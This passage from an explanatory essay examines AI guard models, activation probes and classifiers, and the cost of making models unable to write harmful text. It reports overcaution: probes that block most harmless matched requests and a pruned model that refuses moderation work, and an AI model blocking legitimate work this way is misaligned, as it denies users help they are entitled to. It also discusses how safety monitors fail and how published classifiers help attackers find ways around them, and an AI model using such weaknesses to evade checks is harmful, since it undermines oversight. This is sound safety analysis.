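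A probe of this kind depends on what the assistant's activations contain, so the model that writes is also partly the one that recognises harm. A company that filtered harmful text out of the assistant's training data might also weaken the probe. An ordinary guard model avoids this dependence but takes more compute to run. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that each probe is also tied to a particular version of a model, so an update may make it unreliable.

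### The errors guards make

Published accuracy figures vary greatly with the test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), four leading guard models have similar overall F1 scores, between 82.8 and 84.9 out of 100. But in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scores 98 on one collection of requests and 51 on another.

The hardest cases are harmless requests on the same subject as harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built probes for five open-weight models using ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 matched pairs. Each pair contained a harmful request and a similarly phrased request for legitimate work on the same topic. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 with a Llama model.

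Fitting the thresholds to matched pairs helped only partly, and the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. But when Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, they could make the distinction in all three models he tried. The information was therefore in the activations, and the original probes had learned mostly to recognise dangerous subjects. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which probes still flagged requests after researchers replaced "bomb" with "bread".

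Guards that read replies can take a similar shortcut. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight guard from Astroware AI that scores a reply token by token, so a program can stop the reply partway through. They tested the first version on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and it judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and a guard that ignored the replies would get none, because it would give both replies the same verdict.

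The training data explains the failure. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe replies contained any safe text before the harm began, so the guard could do well in training by judging the request alone. The developers then trained it on 106,043 more replies, including many that became harmful partway through. In the company's own results, the F1 score on six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%.

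Even an accurate guard only detects harm. The assistant still has to explain the shopkeeper's note and give advice, so moving recognition into a guard protects against harmful replies but does not improve the explanation or the advice.

Classifiers also let a company offer the same model with different permissions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted customers can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 used a different arrangement, in which classifiers sent some flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer.

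Fable's safeguards don't remove any ability from the model, since Mythos has the same parameters. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's classifiers will also block some harmless or borderline uses, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about Astra. Such safeguards work only while the company keeps the parameters private.

Publishing a guard has risks too. In November 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI had released safety classifiers with their parameters. David Krueger, a professor of AI safety, told the magazine that this could help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can study the classifiers to find ways around them.

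### What published rules allow

Developers' rules mostly restrict what a reply makes possible rather than which subjects it can mention. Under OpenAI's safe-completions policy, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may describe common car-theft methods in general terms, but it may not give instructions someone could follow. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information it could otherwise provide.

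HaloGuard's 2026 rules make a similar distinction for replies. They allow conceptual, defensive, clinical and historical discussion of dangerous subjects, so a reply to a question about arson can explain how investigators examine a fire. But they count a reply as unsafe if it begins with a refusal and then gives a usable procedure. Anthropic's rules for its classifiers allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain controlled chemicals.

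Quoting, translating and depicting raise a different issue, because the harmful text is itself part of the reply. OpenAI covers these in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises the rules in the version of February 2025:

- Sexual content involving minors is always forbidden, even if the user supplies the text and asks only for a change to it.
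- Dangerous information and sensitive personal data are restricted, but the model may transform such material when the user supplies it.
- Erotica and gore are acceptable in appropriate contexts, and the model may also transform them.

The summary also lists a rule that the model should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content, and translation is one such transformation. A strictly receive-side model could not follow that rule, because the transformed text would often be harmful on its own.

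Models may not always follow such rules. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

### What a model would lose

If the shopkeeper's note is in a language the police don't read, a court needs a translation that is as threatening as the original. "It would be a pity if your shop burned down" must not become "I hope your shop doesn't burn down". To translate the note, a model has to find words that carry the threat, which is close to writing a new threat. A summary such as "the sender hints at arson" would show that the model understood the note, but it would replace the evidence with the model's interpretation.

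Quotation is easier to preserve. A historian who wants to rebut a piece of propaganda has to show readers what it claims. A model that can read propaganda but not write it could refer to passages by number and let an ordinary program insert them, without producing the words itself. This wouldn't help with a summary that has to convey why the propaganda was persuasive, or with an imagined reply from its author.

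Fiction depends much more directly on the ability to write harm. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well current models play characters on a four-level moral scale, from moral paragons to villains. The models' portrayals became less faithful at each level down the scale. They had particular difficulty with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. This weakness would make a model less useful to a novelist, or to someone practising how to respond to a manipulative relative.

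The models in this test had normal safety training, not pruned parameters, so they may have been able to write better villains than they did. The study therefore measures a drawback of discouraging harmful writing. A model that had truly lost the ability would probably write a worse villain, and no instruction from the user could get it to write a better one.

Researchers also need harmful text to build and test safeguards. Astroware AI trained HaloGuard on about 198,000 unsafe English replies. Some of the replies in the first training set came from models with reduced safety training, which the company used because they readily gave harmful answers. For its system cards, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, without safeguards, to measure what the model could do if misused. If no model could write harmful text, people would have to write it themselves, and guard models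 like HaloGuard would probably be worse.

Attempts to stop a model from writing harmful content can interfere with moderation, even though moderation seems to need only understanding. The pruned Qwen model, for example, could still judge most requests correctly but usually refused to unless the researchers began its answer. A model that refuses like this would be of little use to moderators or to people who label abusive posts for research.

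### Where the losses matter less

Many products need none of these abilities. A moderation system has to sort posts and give reasons, and a program that screens job applications or school messages has to detect threats, not write them. HaloGuard's English model has 0.8 billion parameters and returns a probability for each token instead of text. Its developers started from a general language model, so it may still contain some of what it needs to write, but people who use the guard as intended would lose nothing if that ability were gone.

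The case for removing the ability is strongest when a developer publishes the model's parameters. Anthropic can give Fable's and Mythos's users different permissions only because it runs the model itself. If it published the parameters, users could leave out the classifiers, so everyone would effectively have Mythos. Any other ability left in an open-weight model is also available to everyone.

A general assistant on a company's own servers, by contrast, serves translators, historians and novelists, and the company can watch for misuse and correct the guard when it fails. Making that assistant incapable of harmful writing would deprive these users of text they legitimately need, to prevent misuse that other safeguards can partly control. The restriction may be justified for the most dangerous technical knowledge, since few people have a legitimate need for it.

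A developer could also divide the work between models. One model, kept on the developer's servers, would write harmful examples for testing and for training safeguards. The published model would only learn to recognise such text, so translators and novelists would still need access to a model that can write it.

### When the same word is harmful and harmless

All these arguments assume that we can tell which outputs are harmful. Suppose a post insults a neighbour with an ethnic slur, and a moderation assistant writes a report on it. The report has to record which word the author used, because the platform's rules or a later appeal may depend on it. The report then contains the same slur as the post, but as evidence of the attack rather than as an attack on someone.

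Philosophers call this the difference between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models often failed to make this distinction. As a result, they flagged *counterspeech*, in which people quote a harmful statement to object to it, as hate speech or misinformation. Teaching the models the distinction in their instructions reduced these errors.

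A rule based only on tokens can't make the distinction. Imagine a moderation service whose assistant writes the slur in 1,000 replies, 990 times in reports and 10 times as an insult. A rule that blocks the word stops all 10 insults, but 99% of the replies it blocks are legitimate. In a general chatbot the proportions could be reversed, and the same rule might work quite well. Token rules also flag words used in unrelated senses, such as "coke" for the drink or "kill" in "kill the lights", both listed by Lenin and colleagues among the typical causes of false alarms. And they miss the shopkeeper's note, because it contains no offensive word.

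Schwarz expresses the general problem as a function:

harmful or harmless = f(text, intent, context)

Context includes who is asking, for what purpose and with whose permission. If two cases have the same text but different intentions, no rule based on the text alone can classify both correctly. Some of this context never reaches the model. A request to analyse a malicious program may come from a hospital's security team or from someone planning to attack the hospital, and the model cannot verify which from the chat.

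When researchers test the output condition, raters who see only the reply will count the moderation report as harmful, and may miss a reply that is dangerous only in combination with the request. Raters need to see the whole exchange, which Anthropic's newer classifiers also evaluate, and researchers have to specify who is supposed to be using the model.

It also limits what methods such as SLUNG can achieve by labeling risky tokens. If a developer labels every slur as high-risk, the model learns not to write accurate moderation reports. If the developer labels slurs in reports as low-risk, the model learns to write them and has to rely on context to decide when. A useful moderator therefore has to be able to write some harmful words. Understanding and production are easier to separate in longer texts, because a model that can repeat a slur or quote a threat may still be unable to compose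 a convincing threat of its own.
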